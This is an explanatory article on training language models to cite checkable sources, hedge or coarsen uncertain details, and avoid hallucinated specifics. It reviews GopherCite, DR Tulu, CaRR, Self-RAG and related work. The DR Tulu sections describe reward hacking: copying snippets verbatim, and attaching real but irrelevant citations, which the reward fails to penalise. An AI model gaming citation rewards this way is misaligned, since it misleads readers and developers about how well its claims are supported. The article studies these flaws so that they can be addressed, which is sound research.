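# Training language models to cite checkable sources, mark uncertain claims and avoid unsupported detail

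## Unverifiable details and what a model can do about them

A language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its answers often contain exact dates, figures, names and references, some of which have no basis in anything the model learned in training or read while answering. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. To reduce this problem, developers mainly train models to cite a source that supports a claim, indicate their confidence in it, or give a less precise answer that they can support.

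In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes a typical case. In April 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise a research paper he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative. Members of two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analysed the poems to learn what the writers knew and thought about it. The researchers did not measure memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. Claude also gave the wrong year for the paper, 2019.

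Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was Illingworth's own. If someone else had written it, Illingworth could not have spotted the error from the summary alone, and an exact percentage makes a sentence seem already checked. This is one person's experience with the best model of that month, and Illingworth reports far fewer invented details since. The usual fault now is a summary that claims more than its real source does.

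### Claims and the details inside them

The first step in checking an answer like that one is to split it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information a reader can check on its own. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split model-written biographies into such claims, looked each one up in Wikipedia, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. They graded claims rather than whole sentences because a sentence from ChatGPT at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

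Splitting an answer into claims takes judgement, because not everything in it is a claim about the world. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter which treats all text as checkable will penalise a model for its examples and hypotheticals. Opinions also need care, and the instructions in *TriQua* (2026) turn a report that critics found a film thrilling into the checkable claim that they expressed a positive view of it.

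A specific is an exact detail within a claim, such as a day, a figure, a name or a reference. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which contains a nationality, a profession and a date. A model may have high confidence in the year and low confidence in the day. Splitting the sentence into claims misses that difference if the date stays whole, as the definition of Min and colleagues allows. *CLATTER* (2025) sets a stricter test, under which a claim is atomic only if it cannot be split into smaller parts with distinct truth values. The birth date fails that test, since the year can be right and the day wrong.

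### True, known, sourced, checkable

Four properties of a claim are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the model knows it, whether an available source supports it, and whether the reader can check it.

A claim is true if it agrees with the world. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) test whether a model knows an answer by asking it the same question several times, with no documents in view, and counting the answer as known if a large enough share of the replies is correct. Being sure is a weaker condition than knowing, because a model is sure of an answer if it would give the same one again, even if that answer is wrong. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) note that models can confidently repeat false associations picked up in training. They therefore measure confidence by agreement among a model's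 replies, and correctness against an outside reference.

Sources usually reach a model through retrieval, in which a search component fetches passages and the model answers with those passages in view. A source supports a claim when its text is enough to establish the claim, but a supported claim can still be false because sources contain errors. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose text credited a film director with several awards for a debut, while the article's own table correctly listed one. A claim can also be true without the source supporting it. Min and colleagues marked down a statement that an actor had given money to charities because the actor's page did not mention it, but the omission does not show whether the statement is true.

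Whether a reader can check a claim depends on the reader as well as the source. A page reference to a book in the next room is more useful than a link to an archive the reader cannot access. Illingworth estimates that checking a figure takes about two minutes when the source is open to all.

A model can often answer questions that its sources can't, and vice versa. Sun and colleagues sorted 11,108 trivia questions by whether Llama 2 13B, a model Meta released in 2023, could answer them unaided and whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. The model and the passages both had the answer for 33% of the questions, only the model for 18%, only the passages for 25%, and neither for 24%. A current model could answer more questions unaided, but there would still be some that only the model or only the passages could answer. When neither had the answer, the researchers trained the model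 to prefer "I don't know" even over the correct answer, reasoning that rewarding a lucky guess may encourage speculation.

The table below uses the model's confidence instead of its knowledge, because no answer key is available during use. Each cell gives an example and a suitable response.

| | Model sure | Model unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Source at hand** | Einstein's year of birth, with an encyclopedia entry in view. State it and cite the entry. | A date of death from an obituary that may concern a namesake. Cite the obituary and state the doubt. |
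| **No source at hand** | Canberra as the capital of Australia, recalled from training. State it without a citation. | The birthday of a little-known person. Mark the doubt, give a rougher date, or leave it out. |

Lacking a source for a claim is therefore different from being unsure of it, and one mark cannot indicate both. Illingworth recommends a standing instruction that tells the model to mark any claim it cannot source as unverified. This is sensible for someone about to repeat a claim in print, but it does not work as a signal of doubt, because the model would mark the claim about Canberra and leave the obituary unmarked.

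### Five ways to handle one date

Take the invented sentence "The botanist Henrike Valdorf died on 14 March 1871." Suppose a model, asked repeatedly for the date, nearly always gives 1871 but varies the day. It has five choices.

- Assert: "Valdorf died on 14 March 1871."
- Cite: "Valdorf died on 14 March 1871, according to the obituary in her university's yearbook," with a link to the page.
- Mark: "Valdorf probably died on 14 March 1871."
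- Coarsen, which means replacing the claim with a less precise one that it implies: "Valdorf died in 1871."
- Omit: describe Valdorf's work and leave out the death. If the date was the whole question, this becomes a refusal to answer. Both count as abstention.

Plain assertion suits claims the model has good grounds for, and hedging all of them would make a text tiresome to read. In this case, though, plain assertion hides from the reader that the day is a guess. Citing the yearbook is the strongest choice if it exists and gives that date. Otherwise, the answer contains two false details.

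Marking an uncertain claim keeps the information and adds a warning. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for marking as a third option besides answering and abstaining, because readers can treat an error offered with suitable doubt as a hypothesis. They concede that the mark must vary with the model's actual confidence in each answer, since readers learn nothing from hedges applied equally to everything. Ellinger and Groh point out that a mark can also be ambiguous. "Probably March 10, 1879" leaves unclear whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Giving only "1879" avoids this ambiguity, and a writer can also state the year plainly and mark only the month, as in "in 1871, probably in March".

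Omitting uncertain details is safe but can discard correct information. Goren and colleagues point out that refusing to write a biography over one doubtful date may throw away dozens of other sentences. Deleting only the date still loses the year, even if only the day is in doubt. They illustrate the case for coarsening, or making a claim less specific, with a 2023 demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard. Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were nearly two decades older, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value afterward. If Bard had said only that the telescope took pictures of such a planet, the statement would have been true and still informative.

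However, making a claim vaguer helps only when the exact version is broadly right but wrong in its details. In the 27% example, the study had nothing to do with memory, so "about a quarter" and "poetry improves memory" would have been just as false.

### Why ordinary training favours the specific guess

Models with ordinary training tend to state things as fact rather than express uncertainty. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of building a model.

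In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the words of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if every sentence in that text is true. They compare writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this task if a statement counts as valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above a fixed cut-off. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. The exact bound includes two corrections, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

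A model can easily tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern distinguishes a person's birthday from the 364 plausible wrong dates. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the proof implies that the error rate should be, roughly, at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of things seen only once.

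This floor applies only to pretrained models. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, and the second stage, post-training, could move a model some way in that direction. Developers have three main tools for doing this.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the desired answers to a set of prompts. Yona and colleagues point out that these examples are fixed, while knowledge differs from model to model. If a model has already learned a fact, training it to answer "I don't know" teaches it to express false doubt.

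Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Sun and colleagues used, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a separate scoring model.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average.

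The result then depends on how answers are scored. The score may come from an answer key, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Each can favour confident guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models reproduce this preference. Judge models sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct.

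The second part of the argument is that most tests of language models reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even a random birthday has one chance in 365 of being right. This grading also favours a precise guess over an honest but vague answer. If a question asks for a date, "September 30" might match the key, while "Sometime in autumn" earns nothing from a strict grader even when it is true. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors.

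*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrong and declined to answer about half. If each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

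How large should the penalty be? Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold *t*, the confidence above which a model ought to answer, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure of the day Valdorf died can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, and should keep the date to itself. If it is 95% sure of the year, and the grader accepts a year as correct, "1871" has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. Few graders do accept it, and how much credit a year deserves beside a full date is a question about measuring informativeness.

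The proposal also requires telling the model the penalty within the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer judging by accuracy would have dropped it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised all four scores, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

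They also reran the two smaller OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the questions unanswered under the ordinary prompt, but only 1.5% when told that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%, slightly ahead of o4-mini, and its errors rose from 21% to 77%. Leaving more questions unanswered under the ordinary prompt had therefore prevented about 56 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost about six correct ones.

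The results concern which behaviour a score rewards. OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is through developers, who use scores to choose data, methods and finished models. This is plausible, but the experiment did not involve training a model under the new rule to see what would happen. Real users also rarely name a threshold when they ask a question.

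The rule also needs *p*, the model's stated confidence, to match the share of correct answers (calibration) and to separate right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). When the stated penalty rose to 3 or 9 points, all four leading models, without the safeguard, gave so many wrong answers that they scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

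## Training models to cite sources that support their claims

A scoring rule that penalizes errors works only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. Citing sources depends less on this ability because the reader can check the source, but this helps only if the cited text establishes the claim. Developers therefore need a definition of support that raters and judge models can apply consistently to thousands of claims, and a training method that rewards citations that meet it.

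### Testing whether a source supports a claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) gives a widely used definition of when a source supports a statement, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The source supports the statement if an ordinary reader with the source in hand would agree that "According to this source, [statement]" is true. This test doesn't check whether the source itself is right. The statement must first make sense in its context, since nobody can test "she died that year" without knowing who she was and which year it was.

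The obituary of Henrike Valdorf, the invented botanist, might give 1871 as the year of her death but not mention her education. The sentence "Valdorf studied in Uppsala and died in 1871" would then fail the test, because a reader could not agree that, according to the obituary, she studied in Uppsala. If the sentence is split into atomic claims, the claim about her death passes and the claim about her education fails.

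The claim "Valdorf outlived her teacher by nine years" is harder to cite because it depends on two sources. The obituary gives the date of her death, and a letter in an archive dates the teacher's death to 1862. The reader needs both dates to calculate the nine years. AIS allows for this by letting the source be a set of passages.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that turns the idea into two automatic scores. Its program uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. To score citation recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a statement and checks whether the statement follows from them. The claim about the teacher scores 1 if it cites both the obituary and the letter, and 0 if it cites only one. The sentence about Uppsala scores 0 if the program treats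 it as one statement.

Citation precision scores each citation separately. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage cannot support the statement alone and the other cited passages can still support it without that one. Suppose the model adds a third citation to the claim about the teacher, to a history of a botanical garden. The claim is still supported without the garden history, but not without the obituary or the letter, so precision is two out of three. Two obituaries that both give the year of death would pass, since each is enough alone. Partial support gets no credit in either score. If a statement lacks full support, all its citations count as failures, including one that supports half of it.

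### GopherCite and the verified quote

DeepMind's GopherCite was an early attempt to train a language model directly to support its claims with sources. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They built it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gave the model text from the resulting pages. The model then wrote a single string containing a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document, with fixed symbols around each part.

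The symbols let a program control what the model quoted. Once the model opened a quotation, the program allowed only words that continued an exact passage of the document. This prevented the model from making up quotations, though it could still choose useless ones.

There was no good collection of answers in this form to train on, so the researchers showed Gopher a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and paid people to rate whether each was plausible and supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The researchers told raters to mark an answer unsupported if they needed any further information or happened to know that the answer was false. As written, this standard is stricter than AIS, which does not require the answer to be true.

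The rest of the training went as follows:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that raters found both plausible and supported, starting with about 5,000. This took only 60 steps, after which the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time even without the program's control.
2. Training a reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers, to predict which one a rater would prefer and whether each was plausible and supported. It saw the quotation but not the rest of the page, as a reader would.
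3. Reinforcement learning against the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model.
4. Collecting ratings of the new model's answers and repeating the cycle.

After training, GopherCite could also use the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate answers it had written. If that answer scored below a chosen threshold, GopherCite returned "I don't know".

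Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 121 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
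| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8 (of 64) | 66.9 (of 16) |

The headline results of 80% and 67% therefore came from two different versions. Reinforcement learning improved first answers on both question sets, but choosing among many candidate answers helped more. The best version on Natural Questions used no reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning made the candidates more similar, so choosing among them helped less. The margins of error are around 6 to 8 points, so it is unclear which of the top two versions is better on Natural Questions. Human-written answers with evidence scored 83.5% on that set.

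Declining to answer the lowest-scoring third of questions raised the results to about 90% and 80%. Using the reward model to choose which questions to decline worked better than using the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

The paper's most lasting result may be that a supported claim can be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out misconceptions, raters found 59% of answers plausible and supported but only 22% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said that firemen burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters marked these answers as supported, though their comments suggest they knew the claims were untrue. The instruction about truth had not covered slogans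 and fiction.

Better instructions would fix only part of this. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model can find little to quote in support of the true answer. Menick and colleagues give a similar example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which could be supported only by a list of every president's occupations. GopherCite was also limited to one quotation per answer, so it could not have supported the claim that Valdorf outlived her teacher by nine years.

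### The reward in a current research system

Deep research systems search repeatedly and write long reports, often with dozens of citations. People would be too slow to check every claim in every training answer, so developers use judge models. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) give a detailed public account in *DR Tulu*. They fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters on about 16,000 examples, mostly written by GPT-5, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using GRPO.

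Every snippet that DR Tulu's searches return has an identifier. When the model makes a claim, it wraps the words in a tag that names one or more of these. The citation reward has two parts, and the first is the share of cited identifiers that exist:

*V* = (distinct cited identifiers that match a returned snippet) / (all distinct cited identifiers),

with *V* = 0 if the answer has no citations.

For the second part, the program extracts the answer's claims and gives each a recall score *r* and a precision score *p*. If a claim has citations, the program joins the cited snippets. A judge model sets *r* to 1 if they fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they do not. It sets *p* to 1 if the joined text is relevant to the claim and 0 if not. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. Then *r* is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not, and *p* is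 1 in both cases. The claim's score combines the two:

*f* = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0.

With *F* as the average of *f* over all claims, the citation reward is

0.6*F* + 0.4*V*.

This scoring is more lenient than ALCE's. A half-supported claim gets *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 1, which makes *f* about 0.67, where ALCE would give it 0. Unnecessary citations may also go unpenalized, because the judge rates relevance once for all of a claim's snippets. The botanical garden citation that cut ALCE precision to two thirds would not lower the score here as long as the joined text still looked relevant. But ALCE treats every statement as needing a source, while this method asks whether a claim needs one, so a model doesn't have to cite the obvious.

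### Working the reward on four claims

Suppose a model answers a question about Valdorf with these claims:

1. "Valdorf died in 1871," citing the obituary, which fully supports it. *f* = 1.
2. "She studied in Uppsala and described forty mosses," citing a university page that confirms only her studies. *f* = 0.67.
3. "Her herbarium went to Berlin in 1880," with no citation. The judge decides that it needs one. *f* = 0.
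4. "A herbarium is a collection of dried plants," with no citation. The judge decides that it needs none. *f* = 1.

The average *F* is 0.67. Both cited identifiers exist, so *V* is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.80. The table shows what happens if the model handles the claim about the herbarium's fate differently and keeps the other claims the same.

| Treatment of the third claim | *f* | *V* | Reward |
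|---|---|---|---|
| State it without a citation | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cite a real snippet about something else | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cite an invented identifier | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cite a snippet that fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Say "I found no source for where her herbarium went" | 1, if the judge asks for no citation | 1 | 0.95 |
| Leave the matter out | none | 1 | 0.93 |

The formula penalizes invented identifiers but gives a real, irrelevant citation the same reward as no citation. If a lenient judge counts the irrelevant snippet as partial support, the reward rises to 0.90. A model therefore loses no reward by attaching a real snippet to a claim it cannot support, and may gain some.

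The reward can increase when a model says that it found no source, although the formula has no term for this. This depends on whether the program extracts the admission as a claim and whether the judge thinks it needs a citation. If the judge thinks it does, the reward falls back to 0.80. In the best case, the admission gets the same reward as a supported claim, which is only 0.02 more than the reward for saying nothing.

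The result is worse when the model has found nothing. An answer containing only such admissions can score *F* = 1, but *V* is 0 because there are no citations, so its citation reward is at most 0.60. That is less than the reward for the original answer about Valdorf, which had one unsupported claim and one half-supported claim. A separate formatting reward, worth up to 1 point, also drops by 0.3 if the answer has no citation. Giving full marks for *V* when an answer neither cites nor needs a source would remove the penalty from the citation reward.

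DR Tulu sometimes reports missing evidence. GPT-5 was instructed to say in its training examples when evidence was thin or sources disagreed. In one sample answer about a gene variant linked to migraine, DR Tulu wrote that the literature it had retrieved contained no direct measurements of the variant's electrical effects. But it cited an article on the clinical features of the disease for this point, and one article cannot show that a measurement is missing from the literature.

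### Copying, and how much the citation reward did

A model can most reliably earn *f* = 1 by copying a snippet's words and citing the snippet. Every claim then has full support, but the answer may be a string of pasted fragments. Shao and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

Shao and colleagues address this through the main reward, which comes from rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model scores one by one. Before training, another model writes some criteria for each question from search results. During training, it reads a group of eight answers with their search results and adds new criteria, including negative ones for habits such as copying. The program keeps up to five of the added criteria for each question, choosing those on which the eight answers differ most. If all eight answers copy, the program drops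 the criterion against copying, which GRPO could not learn from anyway because every answer would receive the same penalty. Shao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a different habit, including irrelevant Python code in answers, which became rarer once a criterion penalised it.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size with a similar mix of rewards, weighted 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for citations, 0.2 for format and 0.1 for searching. The table compares both models on scientific questions from AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2. The judge model that scored the citations came from a different company than the judge used to train DR Tulu.

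| | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before this training | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu, fine-tuned | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric, fine-tuned | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, after reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved citation in both cases. Precision is now high, but more than a quarter of claims still lack full support. The 2025 version of OpenAI's much larger Deep Research system had a precision of 77.4 and a recall of 43.1 in the same comparison.

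The citation reward's contribution to DR Tulu's gain is less clear. Shao and colleagues turned the reward off after 650 of 4,000 training steps because it had stopped helping and calls to the judge slowed training. They also continued training from step 650 to 1,300 with and without it. The version without it averaged 61.2 across four benchmarks and the version with it 60.6, so the rubrics seem to have driven the later gains in overall quality. The comparison does not measure the citation reward's effect during the first 650 steps.

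Citation quality later fell, and the researchers turned the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. The checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues list partly fit this account. DR Tulu's precision fell from 90.6 at step 1,000 to 88.6 at step 1,900, but ended at 90.5. Recall fell from 76.1 to 73.7 and ended at 71.6, so the extra training with the reward did not restore it. A model can apparently come to cite less fully while its reports improve in other ways.

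The judge's standard also matters. For a test on gene variants, Shao and colleagues told the judge that when only a source's title was available, it should accept the source if the title suggested that the paper was relevant. A title alone would rarely pass the AIS test.

### Checking the details with rubrics

A citation reward checks claims against the sources the model chose, so it cannot detect that the model chose a poor source or left out an important fact. Rubrics can detect both problems, but only for the facts they contain.

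The usual way to write a rubric is to give a model a question and ask what a good answer should include. Zhu and colleagues' program instead starts with a topic, splits it into smaller questions, and retrieves documents for each. It then writes both the rubric and the training question from this tree of questions and evidence, so each factual criterion has a supporting document.

To test the rubrics, the researchers took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names, dates and years, with plausible wrong ones. The original report scored higher than the corrupted one in 93.9% of cases with rubrics from the evidence tree, compared with 86.8% with rubrics written from the question and a search.

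This matters for specifics, since training won't correct a wrong date that it doesn't penalize. But the average rubric has only seven criteria, about four of them factual, while a report may contain dozens of exact details. Most of those details therefore depend on the citation reward alone.

DeepRubric used about 750 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, while a DR Tulu checkpoint with almost the same average score on three benchmarks used 9,700.

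### Evidence that has to form a chain

Some questions need several linked facts. For example, which university employed the teacher of the botanist who first described a certain moss? A model might correctly guess the university from one clue. If training rewards only the final answer, it rewards this guess as much as careful research.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, address this with a reward called CaRR. Before training, a model breaks each question into simple statements with blanks for the unknown names. The moss question gives three:

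- Botanist B first described the moss.
- Teacher T taught botanist B.
- University U employed teacher T.

The program then checks the model's final response in three steps. A judge first looks in the response for a name to fill each blank, then checks whether the cited web pages fully support each completed statement. Finally, the program starts from the answer, U, follows shared names from one supported statement to the next, and counts only the statements it can reach.

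Suppose the model names everyone correctly and its sources support the first and third statements, but not the second. Starting from U, the program reaches T through the third statement and stops, because no supported statement connects T with B. The model gets credit for only one of the three statements, even though two have support. Without this last step, the model could get credit for true facts unrelated to its answer.

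The full reward for an answer is

0.7*A* + 0.3*A* × (*C* / *C*max),

where *A* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, *C* is the share of statements in the chain, and *C*max is the highest share among the answers to the same question. If another answer completes the chain, the broken one earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80 and the complete one earns 1.

DR Tulu's citation reward scores each claim separately, so it does not penalize two well-cited facts with a gap between them. But CaRR never rewards a model for saying that it could not find a source. "I could not establish who taught her" earns 0, the same as a wrong guess, so CaRR creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests. Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding evidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, but their smaller model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions,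 fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. A small reward for declining to answer might be a better compromise, but they did not test one.

CaRR improved the evidence for correct answers. In a sample of BrowseComp questions that all the compared models solved, questions had an average of 10.1 statements each, of which the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model linked 4.5 to its answer. Further training on final answers alone reduced this to 4.0, while CaRR raised it to 5.2. Even with CaRR, about half the statements lacked a cited chain to the answer. Accuracy on BrowseComp with a long context was 20.5% after fine-tuning, 18.9% after training on final answers alone and 24.8% with CaRR.

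The judge's verdicts matched human ones on 95.1% of 164 statements, though these came from only ten responses. The method also needs questions that can be cleanly divided into statements. Zhang and colleagues built their questions from synthetic data and acknowledge that open-ended questions often don't state their requirements.

### Training a model to flag missing support

The rewards so far treat an unsupported claim as a fault to remove. Another approach trains the model to notice and report it.

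In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai and colleagues trained a language model to assess its answers and its use of sources with special tokens. One kind of token marks whether a retrieved passage fully supports, partly supports or does not support the text written from it. Others mark whether the model should search, whether a passage is relevant and how useful the answer is. The researchers first trained a separate critic model on labels from GPT-4 and used it to add these tokens to training texts. The main model then learned to write the tokens along with ordinary words. While it answers, a program can compare possible continuations and favour those with a high probability of the "fully supported" token. Developers can therefore put more weight on support without retraining the model. The model labels its own text, however, so if it misreads a passage, it may also mislabel the support.

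AGREE, from Ye and colleagues' *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (2024), identifies unsupported statements more explicitly. An entailment model checks answers written by the base model, attaches supporting passages where it can, and marks the statements for which it finds none. Fine-tuning on these annotations teaches the base model to cite passages and list its unsupported statements. In use, the system can run a new search for each listed statement, so admitting missing support has a practical use that it lacks under DR Tulu's citation reward.

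*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions and Learning to Refuse* (Song et al., 2024) presents Trust-Align, a method that uses DPO to train models to refuse if the documents do not contain the answer. The worse answer in each training pair has faults such as unsupported claims, wrong or excessive citations, or refusal of a question that the documents could answer.

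Trust-Align's rule differs from that of Sun and colleagues, who preferred "I don't know" only if both the passages and the model's memory lacked the answer. Under Trust-Align, a model that can recall that Canberra is the capital of Australia should still refuse to answer if its documents do not mention it. This suits a legal or medical tool that must answer from an approved collection, but it makes a general assistant withhold good answers. A general assistant would serve the reader better by naming the capital and noting that the documents do not cover it.

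### Citing during writing and after it

A system can retrieve documents first and cite them as it writes, or write first and look for sources afterward. Writing first lets the model use everything it learned in training, but the search may then find a passage that happens to agree with a claim the model based on something else.

In GopherCite's tests on ELI5 questions, quoting sources while writing worked better than adding quotations afterward only after substantial training. To add quotations afterward, Gopher wrote an answer from search results, and a program then picked the sentences that shared the most wording with it. Raters found 42% of these answers plausible and supported. When Gopher, without any fine-tuning, had to write its own quotation as part of the answer, the figure was 21%. Fine-tuning raised this to 36%, reinforcement learning to 46%, and choosing among 16 candidates to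 67%. The comparison is rough and uneven because the program that matched wording also chose among eight answers.

GopherCite and DR Tulu both cite sources as they write, but they order claims and citations differently. GopherCite wrote the claim before the quotation, so it could choose a quotation to fit a claim it had already written. DR Tulu writes the source's identifier before the claim. Neither order guarantees citation faithfulness, meaning that the model used the source in forming the claim, and Menick and colleagues say that GopherCite's method does not attempt to ensure this.

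Chuang and colleagues reward something closer to it in *SelfCite* (2025), without a judge model or human labels. They delete the cited sentences from the documents and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. They also keep only the cited sentences and measure how probable it remains. Together these give the reward

log P(answer | cited text only) − log P(answer | everything except the cited text).

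A high score means that the cited text is both needed and enough to make the model write the answer. The method uses this score to choose among possible citations, and then to train the model to prefer those that score higher. The score measures what influences the model, which is different from what supports the claim. If the model misreads an obituary and takes the year of burial for the year of death, the obituary may score well because it caused the mistake. If the model already knows a fact, deleting a good source for it may hardly change the score.

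### Citing from memory

Retrieval takes time and can return the wrong documents. In *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model can name the training document behind a claim without looking anything up. Ordinary models do this badly and often invent references.

The simplest method, passive indexing, adds each document's title to the end of its text during further pretraining. The model may then learn to recall the title after the exact text, but it struggles when a question words the same fact differently. Active indexing adds two kinds of synthetic exercises. Some name a document and ask about its contents, while others give passages from several related documents and ask for an answer that cites the right title for each fact. The exercises contain about seven times as much text as the original documents.

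When the model is in use, the program lets it cite only titles from the known collection, so it can cite the wrong document for a claim but cannot invent one. The table shows citation precision for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Questions based on | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (ASQA) | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages (ELI5) | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers (SciQAG) | 2.4 | 32.6 |
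| Invented documents, new to the model (RepliQA) | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The gains are large, but about two thirds or more of the citations still fail. For the last two rows, a citation counts as correct only if it names one particular document, so the scores may exclude citations to other documents that also support the answer. The gain on Wikipedia is probably smaller because its titles are often just the name of the thing in question. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from 2025, had no list of allowed titles to choose from, and its precision was 23.0 on the Wikipedia questions and 0 on the web pages and scientific papers.

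A further test shows why repetition is not enough. After extra repetitions under passive indexing, the model could name a document's title 74.6% of the time when given the full text, but only 6.0% of the time when given a question and its own answer, slightly less than before the repetitions. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. This test used only the invented documents, so the model could not have learned the facts elsewhere. The titles were also rarely easy to guess, since in more than 90% of cases at least one wrong title was closer in meaning to the question and answer than the right one.

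Huang and colleagues also found that citing from memory worked better than retrieval when the search returned poor documents, and worse when it returned good ones. Systems that combined the two generally did best. A model could therefore suggest a source from memory when a search fails, but given these error rates, a program should fetch and check the document before showing the citation to a reader.

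## Invented references and sources the model did not use

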